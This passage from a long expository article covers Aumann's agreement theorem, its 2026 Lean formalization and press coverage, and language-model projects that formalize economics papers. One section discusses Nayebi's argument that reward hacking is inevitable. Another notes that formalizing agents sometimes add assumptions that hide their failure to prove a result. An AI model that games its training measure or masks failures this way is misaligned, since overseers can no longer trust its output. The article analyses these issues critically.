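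If she does, an observer of this one problem can't distinguish her from an expected utility maximizer, because each of the other three plans fits some utility function. More generally, suppose a problem is finite and she prefers one option to another exactly when every utility function in a fixed group ranks them that way. If no other plan or random mixture of plans beats hers, then her plan maximizes some weighted average of those functions. Le Roux's proof similarly finds an equilibrium by filling in the missing preferences.

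This gives defenders a theorem, but a weaker one than the argument about AI needs. Some utility function fits Ann's plan in each problem, but different functions may fit her plans in different problems. She could choose B and B this month, and A+ and A the next. No single utility function would then explain her choices, and she still would not pay to exchange A for B. If she planned her whole life in advance as one problem, a single function would fit all of it. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether an AI system would plan this way, which the axioms don't determine.

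Thornley has continued to apply the idea to AI. In an undated LessWrong comment, Thornley (username EJT) discusses an agent whose goal covers only plans that pass a validation check. To be useful, such an agent must prefer some approved plan A+ to another approved plan A, and Thornley suspects that its preferences may be incomplete. LessWrong's *Coherence Arguments* page lists posts on several sides of the dispute, including John Wentworth and David Lorell's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, which came out after Thornley's post, and an older one by Rohin Shah, who states in the title that coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behaviour.

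Citing von Neumann and Morgenstern to show that every agent who avoids exploitation maximizes expected utility misapplies their theorem. The theorem states completeness as an axiom, and its proof has no gap. If the claim about exploitation is itself presented as a theorem, it is false, and Ann's choice of holidays is a counterexample. Formalizing the original theorem would not expose either mistake, and the wording of the formalization may encourage them. Parsert and Kaliszyk, following common usage in economics, call preferences "rational" when they are complete and transitive. A reader who knows only that the theorem covers rational preferences could easily miss that it excludes Ann.

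## Aumann's agreement theorem: what the 1976 proof left unproved

Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem concerns two people who start with the same probabilities and then learn different things. If their new probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, those probabilities are equal, so the two people cannot "agree to disagree". In June 2026 *Fortune* reported that an AI company, Axiom Math, had found a gap in the proof while formalizing it in Lean. The theorem is true and Aumann's main argument is sound, but he stated one supporting fact without proving it. The proof of that fact takes only a few lines.

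### Information partitions and common knowledge

Aumann's model starts with a set of *states*, each a full description of how things might be. An *event* is a set of states, so "it is raining" is the set of all states in which it rains. Each person has an *information partition*, which divides the states into cells that don't overlap. The person learns which cell contains the true state but can't tell the states within that cell apart. They know an event if it contains every state in that cell.

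An event is *common knowledge* between Ann and Bob if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Common Knowledge* traces the first mathematical analysis to a 1967 technical report by Friedell and the first full philosophical analysis to David Lewis in 1969. Aumann was one of three people who later defined the idea independently.

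Nobody can check infinitely many levels of knowledge one at a time, so Aumann used a shortcut. One partition is a *coarsening* of another if each of its cells is a union of the other's cells. The *meet* of two partitions is their finest common coarsening. Suppose there are five states, with these partitions:

| | Cells |
|---|---|
| Ann | {1, 2}, {3}, {4, 5} |
| Bob | {1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5} |
| Meet | {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5} |

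Aumann defined an event as common knowledge in a state if it contains the whole cell of the meet around that state. In state 1, both Ann and Bob know the event {1, 2}. But Ann thinks the state might be 2, and in state 2 Bob would think it might be 3. So Ann doesn't know that Bob knows {1, 2}, and the event is not common knowledge. The event {1, 2, 3} is common knowledge in state 1 because it contains the whole cell.

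The theorem also assumes a *common prior*, meaning that both people assigned the same probabilities to the states before they learned anything. A person's *posterior* for an event E is the probability of E given their cell, P(E ∩ cell) / P(cell).

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose it is common knowledge that Ann's posterior for E is a and Bob's is b. Let C be the cell of the meet that contains the true state.

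1. By the definition of common knowledge, Ann's posterior is a and Bob's is b in every state in C.
2. C is a union of Ann's cells. For each such cell K, P(E ∩ K) = a × P(K).
3. Adding this up over Ann's cells gives P(E ∩ C) = a × P(C).
4. C is also a union of Bob's cells, so by the same reasoning P(E ∩ C) = b × P(C).
5. Therefore a = b.

Aumann published this proof with some hesitation because he considered the result mathematically trivial given the right framework.

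### Two people who know that they disagree

An example in Aumann's paper shows why mutual knowledge is not enough. Four states are equally likely, and E is the event {1, 4}. Ann's cells are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and Bob's are {1, 2, 3} and {4}. The true state is 1.

Ann's posterior is 1/2, because one of the two states in her cell is in E. Bob's is 1/3, because one of the three states in his cell is in E. Bob knows Ann's posterior because it would be 1/2 in any state. Ann knows Bob's because she knows that the state is 1 or 2, and his posterior is 1/3 in both.

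So they disagree, and both know it. But Bob thinks the state might be 3. In that case Ann would think it might be 4, where Bob's posterior would be 1. Bob therefore doesn't know that Ann knows his posterior. The meet has only one cell, {1, 2, 3, 4}, and Bob's posterior varies within it, so his posterior is not common knowledge and the theorem doesn't apply. Bonanno's textbook *Game Theory* (2015) introduces the theorem with a similar example of two people who know they disagree.

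Talking would remove the disagreement:

1. Ann announces 1/2. Bob learns nothing, since Ann would have said this in any state.
2. Bob announces 1/3. This rules out state 4 for both of them. Ann still thinks the state is 1 or 2, so her posterior stays at 1/2.
3. Ann announces 1/2 again. In state 3 she would now have said 0, so Bob can rule that state out. His posterior becomes 1/2.

Ann's second announcement uses the same number as her first, but it carries information that the first did not.

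### The step that Aumann asserted

Aumann described common knowledge in two ways, as an endless list of "Ann knows that Bob knows" statements and by a definition that uses the meet. The proof uses only the second. To show that the two descriptions match, he called a state *reachable* if one can get to it from the true state by steps that each stay inside one of Ann's cells or one of Bob's. In the example above, one can step from 1 to 3 inside Bob's cell, then from 3 to 4 inside Ann's.

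He explained why all the statements in the list are true exactly when the event contains every reachable state. He then simply asserted that the reachable states form a cell of the meet. A full proof needs three observations:

- If a state is reachable, so is every other state in Ann's cell around it and in Bob's cell around it. The set of reachable states is therefore a union of Ann's cells and also a union of Bob's.
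- Every step works in both directions, so different starting points give either the same reachable set or sets that don't overlap. Together these sets form a partition, which is a common coarsening of Ann's and Bob's.
- Any common coarsening has to keep each person's cells whole. It therefore can't separate two states that a step connects, or two states that a chain of steps connects. So no common coarsening is finer.

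The argument also shows that a finest common coarsening exists, which a definition of the meet otherwise assumes. A reader who knows about partitions would fill in these lines without noticing, much as readers of Geanakoplos's first proof filled in a third alternative. The gap is very small by the standards of this literature, and it lies outside the proof of the theorem, in the argument that the formal definition matches the ordinary meaning of common knowledge.

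### The Lean formalization of 2026

Ruiz Chen, Ben Eltschig, Scott Kominers, Ken Ono and Jujian Zhang presented their formalization in a 2026 paper, *We Can't Agree to Disagree, Formally*. Its subtitle mentions "assumption accounting", which means keeping track of the assumptions a proof uses. Axiom Math's public repository, *Agree to Disagree*, contains the Lean files. It includes what the team gave to AxiomProver, the company's theorem-proving system, and what the system produced for two theorems. The first is Aumann's theorem, for which the team also cleaned up the proof by hand, and the second is a version for people who are nearly certain of something rather than knowing it.

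Neither the repository's description nor the press coverage identifies a step that Aumann left unproved. Anyone who formalized his paper in full would have had to prove the claim about reachable states, but the team may have had a different gap in mind.

Lean's general library of game theory, mentioned earlier for its version of Kuhn's theorem, also contains Aumann's theorem. Its documentation first describes a version in which two people with a common prior "share an information-partition cell". This version is trivial because people with the same prior and the same information have the same posterior. The full version uses *self-evident* events, which cannot happen without both people knowing. These events are exactly the unions of cells of the meet, so the full version is Aumann's theorem.

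### How far the common prior can be weakened

The Lean team's work came up at a June 2026 workshop in Paris marking the theorem's fiftieth anniversary, where the computer scientist Scott Aaronson also spoke. A reader named Michael Frank Martin, commenting on Aaronson's blog post *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, praised the Lean proof for bringing out implicit assumptions. Aaronson replied that economists had understood for half a century that the theorem requires a common prior, and that "none of that requires Lean". He asked what anyone had learned from the proof that was not already well known.

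Martin, who is not one of the paper's authors, replied that a common prior is more than the theorem needs. According to Martin, the Lean version requires only that both people's priors give E the same probability within the cell of the meet:

P_Ann(E | C) = P_Bob(E | C)

Steps 1 to 3 of the proof use only Ann's probabilities and show that if her posterior is a throughout C, then P_Ann(E | C) = a. The same steps for Bob give P_Bob(E | C) = b. So a = b exactly when Martin's equation holds.

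No weaker condition could work, but only because the equation restates the theorem's conclusion once the posteriors are common knowledge. The calculation is useful because it shows where the common prior enters the proof, but it doesn't give Ann and Bob a new reason to agree.

A common prior is a stronger assumption, because it guarantees the equation for every event and every cell before anyone has learned anything. Suppose nobody learns anything about the four states. Bob considers them equally likely, while Ann gives them probabilities of 40%, 10%, 40% and 10%. Both give the event {1, 2} a probability of 50%, but Ann gives {1, 3} a probability of 80% and Bob gives it 50%. Each one's probability is common knowledge, so they agree to disagree about {1, 3}.

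A more useful condition lies in between. The theorem holds for every event if Ann's and Bob's priors coincide once both take C as given. For example, they may have started with very different views about whether it would rain. If it is now common knowledge that it is raining, only their probabilities for what happens in the rain have to match.

### What the slogan leaves out

People usually quote the theorem in one sentence: if two people have the same priors and their posteriors are common knowledge, then the posteriors are equal. That sentence omits several conditions built into the model. The shared prior must itself be common knowledge, as must the fact that both people update on what they learn by the rules of probability. Using partitions also requires that nobody mistakes something false for knowledge, and that anyone who knows something knows that they know it.

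People can easily disagree if their information doesn't have to be true. Suppose Ann and Bob agree that a coin is fair, but after the toss, whatever the result, Ann becomes certain it landed heads and Bob becomes certain it landed tails. Each has correctly updated the same prior on what they take to be evidence. Their posteriors for heads are 1 and 0 in every state, so both are common knowledge. No partition can describe Ann's information, because she rules out the true state when the coin lands tails.

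Failing to reflect on one's own knowledge can have the same effect. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be under cup 1, 2 or 3. Bob has no further information. Ann can rule out cup 3 if the coin is under cup 1 or 2, and cup 1 if it is under cup 3.

| The coin is under | Ann still considers possible | Ann's probability for cup 2 | Bob's probability for cup 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup 1 | 1 or 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
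| cup 2 | 1 or 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| cup 3 | 2 or 3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Ann never rules out the right cup, so everything she believes is true. But her probability is always 1/2 and Bob's is always 1/3, so again they disagree openly. Ann's mistake is in the last row. She can rule out cup 1 only when the coin is under cup 3, so if she noticed that she could rule it out, she could infer where the coin is.

Another condition is that the information partitions are common knowledge. The announcement of CREST's *4th Paris Workshop on Game Theory and Language* (2026) and the post *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement* both state this condition explicitly. Aumann pointed out in 1976 that his model implicitly assumed it. He argued that the assumption did not make the theorem less general, because a full description of a state includes how each person gets their information.

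These conditions are part of the theorem's definitions and are hidden only in the slogan. A formal proof that starts from partitions will therefore never expose them. Exposing them would require trying to formalize the slogan with a looser definition of information and failing to prove it.

### Infinitely many cells

Aumann also required every combination of Ann's and Bob's cells to have positive probability, so that the formula for the posterior never divides by zero. This limits each person to countably many cells, which can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

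The restriction matters in Lean, whose library defines any number divided by zero as 0. Suppose someone draws a number at random between 0 and 1. Ann learns the exact number, Bob learns nothing, and E is the event that the number is below 1/2. Each of Ann's cells contains a single number and has probability zero, so a formal version of the formula would give her a posterior of 0/0 = 0, whatever the number. It would then be common knowledge that her posterior is 0 and Bob's is 1/2, and the theorem would be false.

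With countably many cells, the theorem still holds under the same convention. If the whole cell C has probability zero, both formal posteriors are 0. If only some of Ann's cells in C have probability zero, her posterior must be 0 throughout C, and the proof still shows that Bob's is 0 too. A formal theorem could therefore drop the requirement of positive probabilities, although the posteriors would be meaningless in the added cases.

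Green (2010), in *Events Concerning Knowledge*, describes another obstacle, which is that Aumann's definition of knowledge can turn an event that has a probability into one that has none. For instance, "it is raining" might have a probability even though "Ann knows that it is raining" does not. This can't happen if a well-behaved function determines what each person learns in each state. For uncountable partitions in general, whether it can happen depends on the axioms of set theory. Green shows that one extension of the usual axioms implies the generalized agreement theorem.

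In 1984 Lars Tyge Nielsen avoided the problem by replacing partitions with σ-algebras. A person's σ-algebra is the collection of all events for which that person can tell whether the event has happened. Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026) build on this approach in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*. They define an event A as common knowledge on an event B if A contains B, B has positive probability, and both people can tell whether B has happened. They prove that this definition is equivalent to the endless list of statements about who knows what. If it is common knowledge on B that the posteriors are a and b, then a = b. Single states no longer need positive probabilities. In the example of the random number, Ann's posterior is 1 when the number is below 1/2 and 0 when it is above, so her posterior is not common knowledge and the theorem doesn't apply.

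Nielsen also extended the theorem from events to quantities. If two people with a common prior have common knowledge of each other's estimates of tomorrow's temperature, the estimates are equal.

Conditional probability spaces, which Alfréd Rényi introduced in 1955, allow a much broader generalization than Martin's equation, which replaces the common prior but keeps the partitions. Such a space has a separate probability measure for each of many possible pieces of evidence, rather than a single prior, and rules that relate the measures to one another. This is enough to prove an agreement theorem without a common prior, partitions or positive probabilities.

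### Nearly common knowledge

Messages get lost and people mishear each other, so real people rarely have common knowledge in the strict sense. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet therefore replaced it with *common p-belief*, which requires people to be at least p sure of something instead of knowing it, where p is a probability such as 99%. The second theorem in Axiom Math's repository is a version of Aumann's theorem for common p-belief.

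Aumann's averaging argument still works, with a margin of error, when Ann and Bob are only nearly certain of each other's posteriors. It requires an event C such that, whenever C happens, both give C a probability of at least p, and both are at least p sure that Ann's posterior for E is a and Bob's is b.

1. Let D be the union of all Ann's cells in which she gives C a probability of at least p. Her posterior for E is a throughout D, so P(E | D) = a.
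2. C lies inside D and accounts for at least a share p of D's probability. The rest of D can therefore change the average only a little. If c is the probability of E given C, then a lies between pc and pc + (1 − p).
3. The same is true of b, so a and b differ by at most 1 − p.

If both are 99% sure in this sense, their posteriors are at most one percentage point apart.

As Pawlowitsch and colleagues explain, the earlier results on common p-belief did not cover Nielsen's general setting. Their own measure of closeness to common knowledge has two parts, δ for how nearly both people can tell whether B has happened and ε for how much of B lies outside A. The difference between the two posteriors has an upper bound that depends only on δ and ε. They also show that people who exchange information over a noisy channel can still reach agreement.

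### "Broken", then "unproven"

The business magazine's June 1, 2026 story, *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years*, said that Axiom Math's system had flagged an assumption that Aumann stated but never proved, and that "almost every theorem built on top of it" had depended on unexamined foundations. It said the merger guidelines used in federal antitrust cases were also built on it.

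The magazine later changed the headline. The revised version of Lichtenberg (2026), *Economists have been teaching an unproven proof for 50 years*, still mentions an assumption that Aumann stated but never proved. A later sentence had repeated that he never proved it, but now says that he never proved all of the underlying structures. A note explains that the magazine added context from Kominers. The revised article also asserts that the theorem "was never mathematically proven until Axiom tackled it with AI".

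Aumann's 1976 paper does contain a proof, as does an appendix to Bonanno's textbook, and Nielsen's generalization is more than forty years old. The complaint about an unproved assumption is confused, because a proof establishes what follows from a theorem's assumptions, not the assumptions themselves. Whether they hold in a particular case is a separate question.

In the interview, Kominers, a Harvard economist who has taught the theorem dozens of times, made the more modest claim that the proof "was implicitly relying on more than people realized" and that economists had not been teaching the structures it relied on. When he told colleagues about the finding, they replied that it made sense and that Aumann knew it. If they were right, the finding is more about how economists explain the theorem than about whether it is true.

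An attempt to formalize a proof can fail because the proof is wrong, but also because the library lacks some background or the author has chosen awkward definitions. Carina Hong, Axiom Math's chief executive, quoted a saying among Lean users that a proof is wrong whenever nobody can formalize it, but this saying leaves out the other causes. Even when the printed proof does have a gap, as Geanakoplos's third proof did, the theorem can be true.

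The answer to Aaronson's question is therefore that the formalization revealed little that was new. Mathematicians and economists already knew that the theorem requires a common prior, that Aumann's version covers only countable partitions, and that the partitions must be common knowledge. The exact condition in Martin's reply may not have appeared in this form before, but it follows from the printed proof in one line. A formal proof still has some value because it records all the conditions in one place, and anyone who wants to change one can use Lean to see which steps fail.

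### EconLib and antitrust

Axiom Math presented the result as the first from EconLib, a public Lean library of economic theory that Kominers is helping to lead. (Two other libraries, one by Garg and one by Bei, Ma and colleagues (2026), have both used the similar name EconCSLib.) EconLib is modeled on Mathlib, to which hundreds of mathematicians have contributed. In June 2026 the company expected to release EconLib soon and planned to let other economists extend it.

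Kominers hopes the library will be useful in court. Experts in merger cases sometimes argue about the models behind the statistics in the merger guidelines, and a formal version would show exactly what each model assumes. This use doesn't depend on any fault in Aumann's theorem, which is about beliefs and contains no formula for market power. Lichtenberg gives no example of a merger decision that relied on it.

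Brian Albrecht, an economist at the International Center for Law and Economics who often uses Lean, told the magazine that a library of economic theory would "absolutely" help his work. But he said the big disputes in antitrust are about matters such as which companies compete with each other, not whether a result follows from a model. In the Google search appeal, for example, lawyers were arguing about the wording of an earlier decision against Microsoft. Albrecht also thought several people would still have to approve new results, even with Lean's help.

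### From reaching agreement to limits on alignment

Aumann's theorem does not explain how people's posteriors become common knowledge. In the example with four states, three announcements were enough, but people with more information might need far more. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson showed that two people with a common prior can very probably agree to within ε on the expected value of a quantity between 0 and 1 by exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits, however much each of them knows. Agreeing to within 0.1 would take on the order of a hundred bits. He also showed that the two can do the necessary calculations efficiently.

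A reader of Aaronson's blog asked whether two people could follow the procedure and agree about tomorrow's weather or the next election. Aaronson answered that they could try, but that they were guaranteed to succeed only if they shared a prior, were perfectly honest and rational, and had common knowledge of all this. He doubted that these conditions often hold in practice.

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has applied this line of work to AI alignment. Aligning an AI system with people can be seen as getting several agents, some human and some artificial, to agree on how good various outcomes are. In a comment on Aaronson's post, Nayebi summarized what happens when the theory covers many agents and many objectives and no longer assumes a common prior. The results are then *lower bounds*, which show that a task cannot be done with less than a certain amount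 of effort. Nayebi draws two conclusions from them:

| Result | Common prior | Computing power | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann | assumed | unlimited | posteriors that are common knowledge are equal |
| Aaronson | assumed | limited | approximate agreement takes a short conversation |
| Nayebi's first | not assumed | unlimited | aligning agents on all values can be intractable |
| Nayebi's second | not assumed | limited | reward hacking is inevitable when there are very many possible states |

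The first conclusion is consistent with Aaronson's theorem, which is about two people and one quantity. More computing power can't help if the agents have too much to tell each other. Suppose there are a million unrelated objectives, so that agreeing on one reveals nothing about the rest, and each of a thousand agents has to send at least one message about each objective. They would need at least a billion messages, even if every agent could calculate instantly. With fewer objectives, or closely related ones, the number could be much smaller. Nayebi claims only that full alignment "can be" intractable, which allows for such cases.

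Nayebi does not assume a common prior, so these limits don't depend on whether humans and AI systems start with the same beliefs. Aumann's theorem does assume one, along with many other assumptions, so it would be a poor basis for arguing that capable AI systems must come to agree with people. The theorem is also about probabilities, and two agents can agree on the probability of every outcome and still want different outcomes.

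Reward hacking, the subject of the second conclusion, means that an AI system scores well on the measure used to train it without doing what people wanted. A large number of states makes this hard to rule out. If a system could encounter a trillion situations and people have checked its behaviour in a million, almost all of them remain unchecked. But the system might still behave well in unchecked situations that resemble the checked ones. To prove that reward hacking is inevitable, one therefore has to assume something about how the system behaves in the unchecked situations and define how much misbehaviour counts as reward hacking. Axiom Math's Lean proof covers neither step.

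## Formalizing whole economics papers with language models

Axiom Math's Lean proof covered one theorem that economists have taught for decades. Most published theorems get much less attention, and hardly anyone rereads the lemmas behind them. In 2026 Garg, an operations researcher at Cornell Tech, had language models formalize entire papers, lemmas included. The formalizations revealed no fatal mistakes, but at least six of the first 24 papers could not be formalized in Lean exactly as printed.

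### From a paper to Lean code

Garg's library, EconCSLib, covers the field where economics meets computer science, including auctions, matching, voting and online ratings. A coding agent, meaning a language model that can edit files and run programs, does most of the work:

1. The agent lists the paper's definitions, lemmas and theorems and draws a diagram of which results depend on which.
2. It writes the definitions and statements in Lean, in one short file that follows the order of the paper.
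3. A model that has not seen the paper translates the Lean statements back into ordinary notation, and another model compares the result with the printed text.
4. The agent writes the proofs, following the paper's own where it can, until Lean accepts them.
5. It writes a validation report that lists added assumptions, departures from the printed proofs and suspected mistakes.

Models repeat the step 3 comparison at the end, because statements can change while the agent tries to prove them. A later version of the workflow also checks how the statements fit together, because checking them one at a time had missed cases where a term's meaning changed from one statement to the next.

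A person is then supposed to compare the printed and formal statements side by side on a web page, which is far less work than reading the proofs. One paper on rating systems has a statement file of 332 lines, while the proofs for some other papers run to well over 100,000 lines. Garg has not written any Lean.

On July 2, 2026, the library contained 20 complete papers and 4 partial ones, with 986,391 lines of Lean. Gale and Shapley's 1962 paper on stable matching adds only 388 lines, because the shared library supplies the rest. A paper on surge pricing for drivers adds 142,948 lines. The formalizations of three of the four partial papers lack background theory, such as a formal account of how long algorithms take to run. Garg has since renamed the project AppliedModelingLib.

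### Faults in statements

A 2024 paper on recommendation systems contains a bound that appears to be missing a factor of 2. Lean accepted a proof of the bound with that factor included, which is enough for the paper's result about the limit. For example, an error of at most 2/n still shrinks to zero as n grows, just as an error of at most 1/n does. The factor matters more to someone using the bound at n = 10, where the guarantee would weaken from 0.1 to 0.2. The printed bound may be false, or it may be true but need a sharper proof, since proving a weaker bound does not settle which.

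The paper on rating systems has a clearer fault. Suppose a website adds m imaginary reviews to each seller's t real ones, so that a new seller's score doesn't depend too much on the first few customers. If each real review is positive with probability q, the variance of the score is

t × q(1 − q) / (m + t)².

The paper states that giving more weight to the imaginary reviews makes the variance strictly smaller. With 8 real reviews and q = 1/2, going from 2 imaginary reviews to 12 reduces the variance from 0.02 to 0.005. But if q = 1, every real review is positive and the variance is 0 however many imaginary reviews there are. The theorem is therefore false as printed, because it relies on a hidden assumption that q lies strictly between 0 and 1. Without that assumption, the variance still does not increase.

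A 2019 paper studies a procedure in which voters take turns adjusting a proposal, such as a budget. In Lean, the agent proved the paper's Theorem 3 as printed only for the case where the possible proposals fill the whole space. For a restricted set, such as budgets below a spending cap, it proved a different version. It is unclear from Garg's summary whether the printed version is false for restricted sets or only unproved.

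People had already corrected one of the statements that Garg's agent formalized. A 2001 conference paper on auctions for digital goods gave an upper bound on revenue without restricting the kind of auction. The 2006 journal version restricts the bound to monotone auctions, and the agent used that version.

### Faults in proofs

A 2004 paper on dividing goods fairly uses a lemma that an interval can be cut into pieces that nobody values at more than some amount α. The proof chooses the cuts one at a time, and the text appears to place each cut at the smallest endpoint for which everyone values the piece at α or less. That endpoint is the piece's starting point, so the piece is empty and the next cut is in the same place. The proof should take the largest such endpoint. The lemma is true, and the validation report classifies the slip as a typo.

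A 2025 paper on predicting people's demographic groups sketches its main proof, which turns one probability distribution into another. The sketch omits details of this step, including how the probabilities add up when there are more than two groups. The agent proved the paper's bound more directly, from the assumption that predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. It also formalized a fuller version of the original argument.

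Garg mentions other theorems that were true but had incorrect printed proofs, and the agent found new proofs for them. Readers can therefore rely on these theorems, but anyone who wants to reuse a technique from a printed proof has to check the validation report.

### How many papers needed a change

Six of the 24 papers, or a quarter, needed the changes described above. Four needed a change or an extra condition in a statement, and two needed changes only in a proof. The true number is probably higher, because Garg does not name the papers with incorrect proofs of true theorems. Papers with blank entries in the project's status table may also have had faults. The demographic paper's entry is blank, although its validation report describes the underspecified proof.

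The project labels a paper formalized "with caveat" if the result needs any material qualification, such as an added assumption. No paper in the table has this label, so counting faults by label would give zero. The rating paper is labeled simply as formalized, because Garg considered the condition on q trivial. That judgment is reasonable, but it shows how much a count of faults depends on who decides what is trivial.

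The sample is also unusual, so it provides little evidence about ordinary economics papers by other authors. Garg is a coauthor of 14 of the 20 complete papers. An author can tell the agent what an ambiguous sentence means, which makes it easier to finish formalizing the paper and to distinguish a real omission from a misreading. The same author also decides how serious the omission is. The other six papers are prominent, and the many specialists who have studied them should already have found most of their serious errors.

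### How a bad translation can hide a fault or create one

Garg reports that the most common problems so far have been in translating statements. A typical mistake is to list as an assumption something the paper is supposed to prove. Lean then accepts the theorem, and the difficult part of the argument goes unchecked.

A definition can hide a fault in the same way. If the agent had defined a seller's quality as a number strictly between 0 and 1, Lean would have accepted the strict inequality without an added assumption, and the validation report would not have mentioned sellers whose reviews are always positive.

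Translations can also create faults that the paper doesn't have. While working on the surge pricing paper, the agent wrote long proofs to deal with a denominator that might be zero, not noticing that the paper's assumptions rule this out. It also got stuck several times trying to prove that something holds in every case, when the paper's claim allowed exceptions with total probability zero. For instance, a driver's strategy can be optimal even if it includes a bad choice at one exact instant, because the chance of a request at that instant is zero. A less careful user might have reported the first problem as a missing assumption and the second as a false theorem.

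Small changes in word order can also change what a theorem claims. Venturim, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *What Has Actually Been Proved?*, describe a Lean statement about sets of numbers that allows a different constant for each set, while the paper being formalized requires one constant for all sets. In auction theory, the same mistake would turn "some fixed share of the best possible revenue is guaranteed in every auction" into "every auction earns some share of the best possible revenue", which is true of any auction that earns anything.

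### How often translations fail

The best measurement of how often formalized statements are unfaithful comes from mathematical optimization. In *Paper2Lean*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) formalized 20 research papers with language models, and two experts then compared each paper with its Lean statements. Every project compiled with complete proofs. The text gives 21 unfaithful statements out of 494, but the figures for the individual papers add up to 24 out of 497. There are 494 Lean files, which may explain the difference. Either way, the rate is between 4% and 5%.

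The failures were concentrated in seven papers, and in the worst of them a quarter of the statements were unfaithful. Some arose because the system, after repeated failed attempts at a proof, may add an assumption that it flags as missing. Bai and colleagues accept the addition if the rest of the paper supports it, and count it as unfaithful if it restricts the original claim. Adding an assumption can therefore repair a fault in the paper or hide the model's failure to find the proof.

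The status table lists 865 of Garg's statements across the 24 papers, so around 40 would be wrong if they failed at this rate. By July 2026, people had reviewed ten of the statements, all in the paper on rating systems. The project relies on language models to judge the translation of the rest.

Venturim and colleagues tested such judges on 98 definitions and results from three Lean projects. Each judge had to decide which ones the Lean code stated faithfully, while a separate program checked whether the proofs were complete. Two models from different companies each gave the right overall verdict about 92% of the time, but they erred in different directions:

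| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 91.8% | 92.5% |
| Fully formalized results recognized as such | 85.7% | 52.4% |
| "Formalized" verdicts that were wrong | 17.9% | 0% |

Only seven of the 98 items were in fact fully formalized, so the last two rows depend on a few cases. The 17.9% amounts to one or two wrong verdicts per run. Running the same model again rarely changed its verdict, so repetition would not have caught these mistakes.

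A judge that differs from the translator might help more. In Garg's workflow, the judges are copies of the agent that wrote the Lean code, and Garg warns that they may share its misunderstandings.

### Definitions written by experts

A person who reviews every statement in a paper may still not know what the statements mean. For example, one theorem about ratings uses a definition of convexity from Garg's shared library. A reviewer can see that both versions of the theorem mention convexity, but has to open the library to check whether its definition is the usual one. Two of the ten human reviews ended in "uncertain" for this reason.

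Bei and colleagues, whose separate library is also called EconCSLib, start from definitions that experts in the field choose and check. Language models help write the proofs. Their library is much smaller, with a little over 40,000 lines, and includes Arrow's theorem, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and several results about auctions.

Bei and colleagues point out that the two projects could help each other. Garg's papers show which definitions people need, and expert definitions would make the translations easier to trust. Garg's agent already has instructions to prefer definitions from trusted libraries. Axiom Math's EconLib could also supply some definitions.

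Definitions written by experts still need careful reading. Bei and colleagues want definitions to include as little as possible, with further assumptions stated in the theorems that need them. But their type for preferences has completeness built in. A theorem stated with this type cannot apply to Ann, who could not compare Rome with the mountains, and the restriction would not appear in the theorem's list of assumptions. The definition also requires every option to be at least as good as itself, which is redundant because completeness already implies it when the two options are the same.

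The library also contains unsolved problems, stated in Lean so that people and AI systems can work on exactly the same question. One is whether indivisible goods can always be divided so that nobody would envy anyone else's share after any one item is removed from it. The Lean statement requires at least one person. Without this condition, the answer would trivially be no, since goods cannot be divided among zero people.

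So far this approach has not produced a count of faults in published papers. Formalizing recent research is one of the library's future goals.

### A system that asks the author

*PaperFormalizer* describes a system that involves the author throughout. Models review the paper in ordinary language and propose repairs before writing the Lean version. The system stops and asks the author when a sentence has several plausible readings or when a repair would substantially change a main result. To reduce shared mistakes, it normally uses one company's model to write the Lean proofs and another company's model for the plan and one of the final reviews.

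The developers tried it on three of their own papers, which are closer to statistics than to economic theory:

| Subject | Results | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal transport | 12 | all proved as printed |
| Treatment effects in extreme events | 7 | 5 false as printed; all 7 proved after revision |
| Neural causal models | 29 | 15 needed revision; 20 proved, 2 refuted |

The two refuted results could not be repaired, but neither was a main result of the paper. Only 14 of the 29 results needed no revision, so at least six of the 20 proved results must have needed revision first.

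Two of the five false results in the second paper contained separate errors, and the other three inherited one of those errors. The inherited error was a hidden assumption. The paper estimates the effect of a treatment when some unobserved influence is extremely large. It assumes that treatment is independent of how much people would benefit and, separately, of the unobserved influence, but the proof needs treatment to be independent of the two jointly.

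The system's counterexample can be illustrated with a flood relief programme assigned to towns by coin toss. In towns that get the programme, the benefit equals the size of the flood. In the other towns, it would have helped a lot after a small flood and very little after a large one. The numbers can be chosen so that possible benefits have the same distribution in both groups, and so do flood sizes, which satisfies both printed assumptions.

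If we consider only floods larger than some size t and divide each benefit by t, then as t grows, the average in the towns with the programme is 3/2, and the benefit that the other towns would have had approaches 0. The true average over all towns therefore approaches 3/4. The paper's formula gives 3/2 because it treats the towns with the programme as representative of the rest.

The authors kept the formula and added the missing condition, along with a few others that the proof used. They also corrected a limit in the proof. For the floods, the incorrect expression would have given 1/2 instead of 3/2.

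Across the three papers, 20 of 48 results needed revision. This count is not comparable with Garg's six of 24 papers, partly because one error can spread to many results in the same paper. The projects also define errors differently. When the only counterexamples are degenerate cases that readers would exclude anyway, *PaperFormalizer* adds a side condition instead of calling the result wrong. It would probably treat a seller with only positive reviews that way. In the treatment-effects paper, the system also recorded 94 places where it had to make the intended reading explicit, which do not count as revisions.

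### Asking a model to find the error

It would be much cheaper to give a paper to a language model and ask whether the proofs are correct. The economist Alexis Akira Toda tried this with four published papers whose errors Toda had helped to identify or correct. Toda (2026), in *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, asked each model about the faulty result and then, if necessary, pointed it towards the mistake. No proof assistant was involved. The table shows whether a model's first answer identified the known fault:

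| Paper | Fault | Gemini | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tirole 1985 | false proposition | no | no | no |
| Kocherlakota 1992 | wrong proof of a true proposition | no | no | yes |
| Miao and Wang 2018 | "bubble" not used in the standard sense | no | yes | yes |
| Stachurski and Toda 2019 | wrong proof; repair needed stronger assumptions | no | no | yes |

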